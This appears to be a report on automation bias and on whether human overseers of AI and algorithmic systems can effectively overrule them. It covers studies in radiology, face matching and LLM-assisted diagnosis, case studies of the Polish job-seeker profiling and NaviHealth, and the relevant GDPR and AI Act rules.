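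In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without software that marks possible aneurysms. Where the software had marked a harmless blood vessel, the three inexperienced readers said there was definitely no aneurysm in 63% of readings without the software and 23% with it. The three most experienced readers did so in 63% of readings either way. But the inexperienced readers found every real aneurysm with the software, compared with 69% without it. A hospital that withdrew the software from novices to protect them from false alerts would lose those extra detections.

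General knowledge about AI seems to be a poor substitute for skill in the task. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a study from the summer of 2025 in which 44 physicians in Pakistan worked through six written cases. All of them had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the models' output critically. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and the other half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group averaged 84.9% and the second 73.3%, a gap of 11.6 points, or 14 after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the unadjusted gap means an average loss of about 23 points on those cases.

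Physicians could ignore the recommendations, but about 70% in both groups consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research. The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not prevent the harm, but it had no untrained group, so whether training reduced the harm is unknown.

### Missing what the system did not flag

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested ten readers from the English breast screening service, with a median of 14 years' experience, for errors of omission. The readers judged 60 mammograms without AI, then judged the same 60 with it at least six weeks later. For the 14 cancers in the set that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

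False alerts did not harm readers' accuracy in this way. On 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. Readers can inspect a false mark and reject it, but nothing prompts them to look again when a mark is missing. Eye-tracking showed that readers fixed their gaze slightly less often on cancers the AI had missed, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47.

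The unaided round always came first, so the order may have contributed to the difference. AI errors were also far more common than in real screening. The Swedish trial of AI-supported screening is more reassuring about overall results, since it found no increase in cancers diagnosed between screening rounds.

Even so, managers should not assume that operators will catch the system's missed cases at their usual rate. Suppose a system misses ten cancers. At the unaided rate of 71%, readers would find seven of them, but at the aided rate they would find four. Taib and colleagues conclude that whoever sets the threshold should allow for this. Each cancer the system misses is more likely to go undetected than the unaided rate suggests, which is a reason to set the threshold lower.

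### When outcomes contradict the system

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether operators learn that a system is wrong by seeing what happens to their cases. The study involved 105 physicians and 60 fictitious patients, whom an AI had supposedly classified as highly or slightly sensitive to a new drug. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

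Physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, but their ratings averaged 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others.

The physicians had followed the labels and so produced evidence that seemed to confirm them. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 14 of the other 30, simply because more of the first group received the drug. A typical physician also left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how that group did without the drug.

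In a second experiment, with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug. The correct rating was therefore zero, but the physicians' average ratings were 68 and 47. Recovery rates in the two groups were now equal whatever they did, so the difference in recoveries cannot fully explain the physicians' trust in the labels.

The physicians knew nothing else about the disease or how well anyone had tested the AI, so it was reasonable to defer to it at first, but less reasonable to rate the drug so differently for the two groups after seeing 60 outcomes. A fraud team that investigates only flagged claims gets similarly one-sided evidence because it never checks the others. To find out what the system misses, the team also has to investigate a random sample of unflagged claims.

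### Whether the machine is to blame

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information harms reasoning whatever its source. If so, a trial that compares correct AI advice with wrong AI advice shows that wrong advice is harmful, but not that people trust machines too much.

To separate the two explanations, researchers have to give people the same wrong advice and vary only who it seems to come from. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) did this in *Do as AI say* with 265 physicians, 138 of them radiologists. Each physician diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice that was right for six and wrong for two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told half the physicians that it came from an AI system and the other half that it came from an experienced radiologist. Wrong advice lowered accuracy about equally in both groups. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they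 thought it came from an AI, but it influenced their diagnoses just as much.

Other evidence supports the objection. Vinas and colleagues found the same pattern among members of the public in an earlier experiment that did not mention AI. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes research in which earlier answers from both human and computer partners swayed people's judgements of faces.

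Labelling an adviser as human or AI in a short online exercise cannot reproduce the trust that builds up over months of correct answers. A fuller test would give one group a human adviser and another an AI adviser, both with the same long record of being right, and then introduce errors. A third group would have no adviser. If people followed the AI's errors more often than the human's, this would be evidence of a bias towards machines. Comparing each group with the third would show how much harm the wrong advice did.

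If any confident answer can mislead people, lectures about AI will do little to help, and staff also need protection from each other's answers. In Western Australia, for example, the engagement officer's confirmation of an alert adds less if the officer already knows the operator's answer.

### How well people check face matches

Comparing unfamiliar faces is difficult, which matters because police forces defend facial recognition partly by saying that a person checks every match. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), Australian passport officers compared photographs with the people standing in front of them and accepted 14% of the photographs that showed someone else. Some officers were very accurate, but accuracy was unrelated to length of service or training.

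Matches that software proposes are harder still to judge, because the software selects people who look alike. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) used an earlier version of the Cognitec software that British police use to search custody photographs. For each passport applicant, the software picked out the eight most similar faces from more than a million passport photographs. In half the lists, the researchers replaced one of the eight with an older photograph of the applicant. Students had to find the applicant or say that no picture matched.

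The students were right 45% of the time with adult faces, but would have scored 50% by answering "no match" every time. Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better than untrained people, despite an average of eight years in the job. Seven specialist facial examiners, who had more training and spent much of their day comparing faces, scored about 20 points higher. The task was hard partly because the adults' two photographs were taken almost ten years apart on average.

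Software has improved greatly since then, but people have not. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (2026) puts the usual error rate for comparing two faces at 10–20% in ideal conditions, even among professionals. Mueller and colleagues showed Londoners 160 pairs of faces with a system's answers, all of them correct, and told them the system had been over 99.9% accurate on similar pairs. Participants could have scored 100% by always following the system, but nobody scored that high. Rejecting correct answers like this is disuse, but the same people might well have followed the system if it had been wrong.

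A wrong answer from the system can be worse than no answer. In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) showed people pairs of faces, each with a label that was right, wrong or "unresolved". People generally did worse with a wrong label than with an unresolved one. With unresolved labels, they correctly identified 74–88% of matching pairs and 40–69% of mismatched ones, depending on the experiment.

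When most alerts are correct, operators with accuracy rates like these can dismiss many more correct alerts than false ones. An operator who recognised 80% of matches and 55% of mismatches would have dismissed about 57 of the 283 correct alerts in the Western Australia trial, and about five of the nine false ones. Trained police operators may do much better. A force can measure this when it sends staff volunteers past the cameras to test the software, by also recording how many of the alerts the operator confirms. To test whether operators catch false alerts, it should use volunteers who resemble someone on the list.

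*Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (2024) notes that some people match faces almost perfectly while others barely do better than chance. An organisation can therefore gain more by recruiting people based on a face-matching test than on years of service.

### Recording a judgement before seeing the output

The simplest way to protect operators' judgement is to have them record it before the system shows its answer, though this does not stop them from abandoning it afterwards. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) used this order in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, where 94 student and qualified radiographers looked for fractures and other problems in X-rays of arms and hands. After giving their first answer, they saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, then its diagnosis with a percentage for its confidence. The AI's feedback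 generally improved accuracy, but not when the AI was wrong, nor for students on X-rays that showed a problem. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who answered before seeing the AI's analysis did no better overall than those who saw it first.

The main benefit of having operators answer before they see the system's output is that it leaves a record of their first answers. If an operator changes 30 answers after seeing the output, an auditor can count how many changes corrected a mistake and how many introduced one. Without the first answers, both kinds of change look like agreement with the system.

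Having staff examine a case before they see the system's output also takes more time. It is most useful where staff see every case, as in breast screening, because they search the whole image before they know where the system has placed its marks. An organisation that cannot do this for every case could require it for a random sample.

### Confidence figures, warnings and heatmaps

Dratsch has suggested that systems show the probability of each output, according to the Radiological Society of North America. An operator could then spend more time on doubtful cases. In the experiments by Mueller and colleagues, people who saw the system's similarity score were no more accurate than people who saw only "match" or "mismatch", but the second group leaned towards answering "match" and were overconfident about difficult pairs. A figure can mislead operators when the system is confidently wrong,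 as a precise percentage misled the early-stage trainees in the breast-imaging experiment.

Warnings about specific cases may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a trial with 72 physicians trained in using AI. They worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation. This group scored 7.6 points higher than physicians who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

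The result is promising, but the light gave physicians a second opinion on each recommendation as well as prompting them to pay attention, because it was based on the average ratings of three other language models. The trial cannot separate the effect of those ratings from that of the general accuracy figure. Errors inserted by researchers may also be easier for other models to spot than a model's own errors, which similar models may share. Before adopting such a light, an organisation should check how often it turns red on the system's own past errors.

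Evidence is mixed on whether explanations help staff notice AI errors. *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI assisted mammography interpretation* describes a simulation in which six radiologists read 200 mammograms. Automation bias occurred in 36% of cases with deliberately wrong AI output, but in only about 17% when the AI also highlighted the areas behind its answer. The radiographers in the experiment by Rainey and colleagues also saw heatmaps, but wrong feedback still did not help them. Sánchez points out that most explanations are approximations computed after the prediction, so they can persuade people without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

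These results may differ because of what the highlighted area shows. A highlight on plainly normal tissue gives the reader a reason to doubt the AI, while a highlight on something ambiguous may make a wrong answer more convincing. An explanation is therefore most useful when the operator can check it against the image or file. A heatmap also does little to help readers find cancers the AI has missed, because it highlights other areas or nothing at all.

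### Test errors and practice on known failures

Planting known errors among real outputs makes errors less rare and shows how many the operator catches. Papesh and Goldinger's experiment supports this approach, since people missed half as many mismatches when mismatches were common. But making errors more common is not enough, because in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues 30% of the later suggestions were wrong and many radiologists still followed them. Operators who never learn which outputs were wrong have no reason to change, so each test should end with an immediate explanation.

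One operator in Western Australia met a single false alert in ten deployments. Three planted ones would have raised the share of errors from about 3% to 12%. Such small numbers cannot measure one person's skill precisely. If an operator catches 12 of 20 planted errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%, so managers should pool results across a team before drawing conclusions. Staff should know that tests take place, and someone must be able to withdraw a planted alert before an officer or caseworker acts on it. Bainbridge worried that artificial failures would destroy trust, which is another reason to tell staff afterwards which ones were artificial.

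Practice sessions can include errors more freely because no real case is at stake. Gaube and colleagues suggested, but did not test, a library of selected cases to show new users the system's strengths and weaknesses. The indirect evidence favours practice in the task itself. The trainee radiologists who resisted wrong estimates had completed a placement in breast imaging, and the best face matchers were specialist examiners, though selection or prior experience may explain part of both groups' advantage. The trial by Qazi and colleagues casts doubt on whether a general course on AI can replace such practice.

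### How many false alerts to tolerate

If staff reject false alerts better than they find missed cases, an organisation can lower the alert threshold and accept more false alerts at an early stage. The mammography experiment by Taib and colleagues supports this for experienced readers. The aneurysm experiment suggests caution with novices, who recommended a follow-up scan in 21 of 30 readings with false alerts, and in nine when they read the same scans without the software. Some readers also said that legal worries made it hard to dismiss an alert they did not believe.

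Staff take longer to review cases with more alerts. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers spent 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds on cases with none. Over 100 cases, that difference would add up to 15 minutes. However, heavily marked scans may also be harder to read.

At some point staff stop responding to alerts. Sánchez describes an independent test of the Epic Sepsis Model, software that hundreds of American hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Across 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. A nurse who dismissed every alert would have been right about 88% of the time but would have missed every case the system found. If each check took five minutes, staff would spend about 42 minutes for each real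 case the system found. That might be worthwhile for a deadly condition, but a nurse on a busy ward may not have the time.

The acceptable share of false alerts depends on the workplace. A false mark on a scan that a radiologist is already reading is less disruptive than a false alarm that interrupts a nurse. An organisation can lower the alert threshold in steps and use known real cases to measure how many correct alerts staff dismiss. If that number starts to rise, the extra alerts are taking up attention that staff need for the correct ones. The organisation can then raise the threshold again, or put low-scoring cases in a list and interrupt staff only for high-scoring ones.

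Operators cannot detect every failure by looking at individual cases. Hospitals used the sepsis software routinely without recognising how poorly it performed, because each nurse or doctor saw only a few alerts. Clauser recommends that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of local cases. The results should go to the operators so that they know whether the system still deserves their trust.

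### What a training session should contain

A useful session can fit into half a day and should consist mostly of cases from the organisation's own system. Before it starts, a trainer collects about 40 cases with known answers, including correct alerts, false alerts and, where staff would normally see them, real cases that the system missed. The session then has five parts:

- The trainer gives the recent tally of correct and false alerts in plain counts, and explains the conditions in which errors are most common.
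- Operators judge each case alone and write down an answer and a reason.
- They see the system's output and either keep or change their answer.
- The trainer immediately reveals the correct answer and points out what could have exposed the error, such as a difference in the shape of the ears or an out-of-date income record.
- Operators practise an override from start to finish, including what to record and whom to tell if they suspect a wider fault.

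The trainer should score cases where the system was right separately from cases where it was wrong, because a single total can hide what happened. Suppose one operator gets these results:

| | Correct when the system was right (28 cases) | Correct when the system was wrong (12 cases) | Total correct (40 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 22 | 8 | 30 |
| After seeing the output | 27 | 3 | 30 |

The total is the same, but the operator corrected five mistakes and abandoned five correct answers. The session also contains many more system errors than real work does. If the system is wrong in 3% of outputs at work, an operator with the same habits would correct about 173 of their own mistakes in every 1,000 cases and introduce about 12. Telling this operator to trust the system less in general could easily do more harm than good. The trainer should instead go back to the five abandoned answers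 and ask what the operator had noticed at first and why it no longer seemed to matter.

None of these experiments shows how long the benefit of such training lasts. A short unannounced test a month or two later would show whether operators still catch the errors they learned to recognise. After any major software update, the trainer needs to replace the training cases, since the new version may fail in different ways.

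## Checking whether staff can really overrule the system

An operator who spots an error may still be unable to correct it. An adviser in a job centre may see that the software has put someone in the wrong category and leave them there because the queue is long, a change requires a written explanation, or the manager dislikes changes. The adviser has formal authority to change the category but little effective authority. An organisation can take away effective authority without altering the rules.

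### Five conditions for effective authority

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists four conditions for effective oversight, which come from research by Sterz and colleagues. Operators need a way to intervene, the relevant information, the freedom to override, and intentions that fit the job, such as wanting to prevent harm. For an audit, five more concrete conditions are easier to test:

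| Condition | What an auditor asks | Where the answer is |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Can staff recognise a wrong output? | Results on cases with known answers |
| Time | Can they finish a proper check before the decision takes effect? | Length of a careful check, compared with the time per case at work |
| Relevant information | Do they see anything that could show the output is wrong? | The screen and file, exactly as staff see them |
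| Permission | May they change the outcome, and does the change take effect? | A trial override, followed through to the payment or letter |
| No penalty | Does disagreeing cost them anything? | Targets, appraisals, extra paperwork, and interviews without managers present |

Operators need all five. Suppose an adviser sees 30 people in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, which allows 15 minutes each, and the standard interview takes 12 minutes. That leaves 90 minutes a day for questioning the system's results. If a careful reassessment takes ten minutes, the adviser can do nine, and the other 21 people get the system's answer however skilled the adviser is.

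### Job seekers in Poland

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, the software used 24 pieces of data, eight from registration and the rest from an interview. Advisers had to fit answers into fixed lists, such as 22 options for a person's main obstacle to finding work. People in the second profile could apply for the widest range of help. Around 30% were placed in the third, for people with serious difficulties. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that this group lost access to most employment programmes and could not appeal. An adviser's power to change the profile was therefore their main protection.

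Early figures showed that advisers changed just under 1 in 100 profiles, and researchers later put the share below 4%. This low rate is not reassuring, because in an official evaluation 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed.

All five conditions were weak. According to the EDPS, advisers had too little training, no clear guidance on when to override, and excessive workloads. The ministry kept the scoring formula secret, so advisers could not see why someone had been placed in a profile. Placement depended partly on a quota, because officials had tuned the formula to put about 60% of people in the middle profile and 20% in each of the other two. They later changed the target to 70% and 15%. Even an adviser who knew a job seeker's circumstances well could not tell that the person had moved to another profile because the ministry had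 adjusted the proportions.

The rules allowed advisers to override the software, but some local managers discouraged or even banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Advisers could agree with the software in one click and with little risk. They had to give a justification only when they disagreed, which took time and left a record with their name on it. AlgorithmWatch adds that advisers feared trouble with supervisors if anyone later questioned the decision.

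The override rate also missed some of what advisers did. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, found that some worked around the software without openly correcting it. An adviser who thought someone belonged in the second profile could choose interview answers that would produce it, and the record would then show no disagreement. This may have helped individual job seekers, but nobody could review the reasons, and different advisers could treat people in similar circumstances differently. Auditors can look for answers that staff changed after seeing the result, and for an unusual number of scores just on the favourable side of a boundary.

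More training for advisers would have fixed only part of this, because it would not have changed the ministry's secrecy or the managers' bans. *How Context Matters*, another study of the Polish system, groups the influences on advisers into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology.

### Targets tied to the prediction

Staff at the American company NaviHealth seem to have had the competence and information that Polish advisers lacked. NaviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, manages patients' care after hospital for insurers. Its software, nH Predict, compares a patient with six million others in a database and predicts when they will be ready to leave a nursing home. Casey Ross and Bob Herman investigated it for the medical news site STAT, in a series that The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* reprints. The software predicted that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered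 shoulder, would be ready to leave after 16.6 days. Her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, although her notes recorded that she could not dress herself or push a walker without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's conclusion "at best, speculative".

NaviHealth told its case managers to keep stays within 3% of the length the software projected, and later narrowed the target to 1%, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT’s ‘Denied by AI’ series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024). The company's physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm even when employees argued that a patient needed a longer stay. Staff who strayed from the predictions risked losing their jobs, according to the reporters' own account in the Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*.

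One per cent of 16.6 days is four hours. Because the target was an overall one, a case manager could perhaps have balanced a long stay against a short one, but the margin is still tiny. For twenty patients with an average predicted stay of 17 days, the predicted total is 340 days, and 1% of that is 3.4 days. If one patient needs four extra days, the case manager misses the target unless another patient leaves early.

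Such a target also makes length-of-stay records useless for judging the software's accuracy. If staff make actual stays match the predictions, the predictions will look accurate. An auditor would have to check other evidence, such as readmissions or appeals. According to STAT, federal records show that insurers or outside reviewers eventually overturned most denials of skilled nursing care.

The company disputes this. NaviHealth told STAT that the tool is a guide and is not used to decide coverage, and UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive that its decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of each plan. The plaintiffs' *Amended Complaint* (2024) in a lawsuit over the denials alleges that the company disciplines and dismisses employees who deviate from the predictions. Potter (2026) reported in September, in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*,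 that the case had survived a major challenge and that UnitedHealth had been required to hand over internal information. Even if the software never formally decided anything, a 1% target would have left staff with very little authority in practice.

A target can do similar damage even if it doesn't refer to the algorithm. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared tax and benefit records and produced debt notices for staff to validate. Managers set targets for the number of notices, and many employees processed notices without properly reviewing them.

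Staff may also put the employer's interests first when they have no target to meet. The EDPS describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system and others did not. One of the two systems used was designed to reduce bias. The professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, whether the company had stated those interests or only implied them. A recruiter who shares a company's preference for young applicants may not see a biased ranking as an error. An employer that wants staff to correct discrimination has to tell them so and accept their corrections even when these go against its other interests.

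### Why people may leave the largest errors alone

In *Putting a Human in the Loop*, on Oxford Law Blogs, Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova summarise their test of whether people who are free to adjust a recommendation correct the errors that matter most. In autumn 2021, 292 students at ETH Zurich predicted other people's results in a maths test from short personal profiles. They could get an estimate from a statistical model or from a person. The researchers chose human estimates that were almost identical to the model's, and told the students that either source was off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average.

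Students who could adjust the model's estimates were less likely to do so when the error was large than when it was small, and when they did adjust an estimate with a large error, they tended to make a smaller change. Predictions that started from the model's estimate became slightly less accurate after adjustment, though that difference could be due to chance.

The likely reason is that the students had little to go on except each person's profile. An estimate is far off when somebody does much better or worse than their profile suggests, so in those cases the profile supported the wrong estimate. A caseworker who can question the person or ask for a document has more to go on, so the result may not hold everywhere. It does give auditors a reason to record the size of each error as well as whether staff corrected it.

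### Working through an override audit

Suppose a system makes 10,000 recommendations, of which 500 are wrong, and two teams each handle an identical set. Each team overrides 300.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 3% | 3% |
| Errors corrected | 200 | 100 |
| Right answers spoiled | 100 | 200 |
| Errors left at the end | 400 | 600 |
| Share of overrides that were correct | 67% | 33% |
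| Share of the system's errors caught | 40% | 20% |

The system alone would have made 500 errors. Team A reduced that to 400 and Team B raised it to 600, although both teams overrode the system at the same rate. With 300 overrides, the total could have been anywhere from 200 to 800.

Override rates from real use are just as ambiguous. An outside audit of VioGén, which Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence, found that officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. If a system is wrong 5% of the time, staff who override 5% of its recommendations may correct every error, or they may override only correct recommendations and double the number of errors.

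Some regulators treat near-constant agreement as a sign that the system is really making the decision. Such agreement is a good reason to investigate, but a bad basis for an override quota. If a manager told Team B to override 5% of recommendations and the team's judgement stayed the same, it would correct about 167 errors and change 333 right answers to wrong ones, leaving 667 errors in total.

To find out whether a team improves on the system, an auditor has to establish the right answer in the 300 cases the team overrode. For yes-or-no decisions that is enough, because the other 9,700 outcomes are the same as the system's. With three or more categories, as in Poland, staff may also replace one wrong answer with another. To find out what the team and the system both missed, the auditor also needs a random sample of accepted recommendations. Team A accepted 300 errors, or about 3%, so a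 sample of 500 would contain about 15 of them. From that, the auditor could estimate the total at roughly 150 to 450, which is imprecise but would expose a serious problem.

Someone has to decide what the right answer was, and a reviewer who knows which answer came from the software may defer to it just as the operator did. The reviewer should therefore see the file without either answer. The audit needs these records for each case:

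- the system's output, its version and threshold, and the operator's first judgement if staff recorded one;
- the final decision, the time spent on it, and the length of the queue that day;
- any changes to the input data after the output appeared;
- the verified answer, for every override and for the sample of accepted recommendations;
- the harm that the error caused or would have caused;
- whether a manager later reversed the override, and what followed for the operator.

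Weighting errors by the harm they cause can change the assessment of a team. If each of the 200 errors that Team A corrected would have cost a claimant £20, and each of the 100 it introduced cost £100, the team saved claimants £4,000 but cost them £10,000.

The results also need a breakdown by group. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites studies of American judges who receive a risk score for each defendant. The judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. They plainly had effective authority, but in these cases using it added their own bias.

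Requiring a written reason only for overrides makes disagreeing with the system more work than agreeing, as it did in Poland. An organisation can reduce that difference by also asking for a short reason in a random tenth of the cases where staff agree.

### Police discretion and the High Court

Police officers have wide formal discretion over facial recognition alerts, but in the early London trials they questioned the alerts less than the rule-makers assumed. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray observed the Metropolitan Police's trials and reported their findings in 2019. Green cites their conclusion that officers "overwhelmingly overestimated the credibility" of the system, judging matches to be correct at three times the true rate. The Met's alerts are now almost always correct, so officers can no longer overestimate them by that much.

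The summary of the High Court of Justice's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026) describes a false match near London Bridge on 23 February 2024. The system matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, with a picture of his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers stopped and questioned Thompson and asked him to prove his identity. When he declined to give fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him.

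Brothers can look very alike, so it is understandable that the operator did not reject the match. The officers in the street had better evidence, because they could talk to Thompson. Any of them could presumably have ended the stop, but in practice Thompson had to prove that the match was wrong. A force could strengthen its officers' effective authority by stating in advance what evidence is enough to let someone go. An auditor could then check how long people remain under suspicion after a false alert.

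Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the Met's facial recognition policy in court. They argued that it left officers too much discretion over where, why and against whom to use the cameras, and so breached their rights to privacy, expression and assembly. On 21 April 2026 two judges dismissed the claim. The policy allows deployments only at hotspots for crime or missing persons, in protective security operations, or where intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be in a particular place. It also sets criteria for watchlists and requires senior authorisation and a proportionality assessment for each deployment. The judges found these limits clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. They contrasted them with the South Wales Police rules that the Court of Appeal had criticised in the earlier *Bridges* case for lacking clear criteria on whom to list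 and where to deploy.

The ruling leaves a good deal undecided:

- The policy dates from September 2024, more than six months after officers stopped Thompson. The judges held that it breached neither claimant's rights, which is not a finding that officers handled the stop well.
- The claimants did not argue that live facial recognition is unlawful in principle or that the policy is disproportionate, and they brought no claim under the public sector equality duty.
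- The judges did not assess how well the technology works, and they refused to admit expert reports on its effectiveness and geographical reach.

The discretion at issue belonged mainly to the people who plan and authorise deployments. A force could have a lawful policy and still employ operators who approve every alert, so whether an operator at a screen or an officer in the street can effectively reject one is a separate question. The ruling does not bind the Court of Appeal.

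### What the law requires

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision with legal or similarly serious effects that rests solely on automated processing. The right has exceptions, such as when the person consents. An organisation cannot avoid the article by having someone merely sign off the output. European guidelines quoted in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) rule out "fabricating human involvement" and require oversight that is more than a token gesture.

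In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied Article 22 to SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated credit scores that banks used to decide on loans, and it argued that it made no decisions itself. The court held that producing the score is already an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Whether a decision is automated therefore depends on how far the score determines the outcome, even if someone at the bank gives final approval. The EDPS similarly recommends that organisations treat a system as if it were deciding alone when staff rely heavily on its recommendations.

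Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the systems. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If a system identifies people remotely by their faces, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national lawmakers can exempt the police if they consider this disproportionate.

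These duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, as in recruitment, credit, welfare and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that is part of regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, anyone in the EU who wants to challenge a token check has to rely mainly on the GDPR.

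In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the domestic version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved, and the organisation must consider how far profiling produced the result. The Act lets organisations automate more decisions, provided they tell people, let them respond and contest the decision, and offer human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data. Under the Information Commissioner's long-standing guidance, a decision that a person merely rubber-stamps still falls under the rules on automated decisions, and reviewers must weigh all the available information.

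None of these rules specifies how much time a reviewer needs or forbids employers to penalise disagreement, though "support" in Article 26 could cover both. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues that the two EU laws neglect the quality of oversight and the place of overseers in a system's wider governance. An organisation can have a job description and a training certificate for every operator while its staff still rarely overrule the system, as in the Polish job centres.

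### Green's case against relying on overseers

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks that better wording would not solve the problem. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 stress that staff keep their discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". Green argues that all three approaches rely on people to judge when to override an algorithm, but most studies find that people override algorithms in the wrong cases and that explanations and training do not reliably help.

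Green's more original argument is that oversight rules make flawed systems easier to adopt. An agency can promote an algorithm as more accurate than its staff, then respond to critics who point to errors by saying that staff check every decision. Austria's employment service, for example, praised its algorithm as objective and precise but told critics it was only a "second opinion".

The Wisconsin Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, as long as they kept their discretion. It then upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because there is no reason to use the score unless it improves sentencing, which it can only do by changing some sentences.

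In an experiment at ETH Zurich, 66% of students chose a model's estimate over that of an equally accurate person when they had to accept the estimate unchanged. Letting them adjust it raised that share by seven percentage points and made students more confident, although their adjustments did not improve the predictions.

Green's alternative moves the main check from the individual operator to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in a public report, and some uses would be banned outright. The report would cover how far the decision calls for individual judgement and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

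| | Little need for judgement | Great need for judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm only where research shows that it helps | People decide alone |
| Trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm mainly or wholly decides | People decide, with the algorithm only where research shows that it helps |

If people are to work with the algorithm, the agency would first test how well they do so, with members of the public and then with practitioners. The report would need approval from an elected body or through a public consultation before the system went into use, and monitoring would continue afterwards. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, which city departments may not use without the council's approval.

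The Polish system, with its secret formula and its quotas, would probably have failed such a review. The state audit office found it ineffective and potentially discriminatory, and the human rights commissioner took it to the Constitutional Tribunal. In 2018 the tribunal ruled against it on the narrow ground that parliament, not the government, should have specified the data it used. The government then scrapped the system, about five years after its launch.

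Those five years are also the best argument for keeping individual oversight. A job seeker in the wrong profile in 2015 could not wait for the tribunal, but an adviser with effective authority could have corrected the profile the same day. An institution approves a system for its overall performance, and a system that deserves approval may still be wrong about a particular person. Staff can also be good at correcting such errors. Green cites an evaluation of a child-welfare algorithm in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of its mistakes. Institutions have weaknesses too. British police chiefs, for example, gave in to their own forces over the threshold for custody-photograph searches.

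Green would keep human oversight but stop presuming that it works. By that standard, an agency with evidence that its staff perform like Team A in the audit can fairly count their checks in the system's favour. An agency whose staff perform like Team B, or that has never measured their performance, should judge the system as though nobody were checking.

### Who takes the blame

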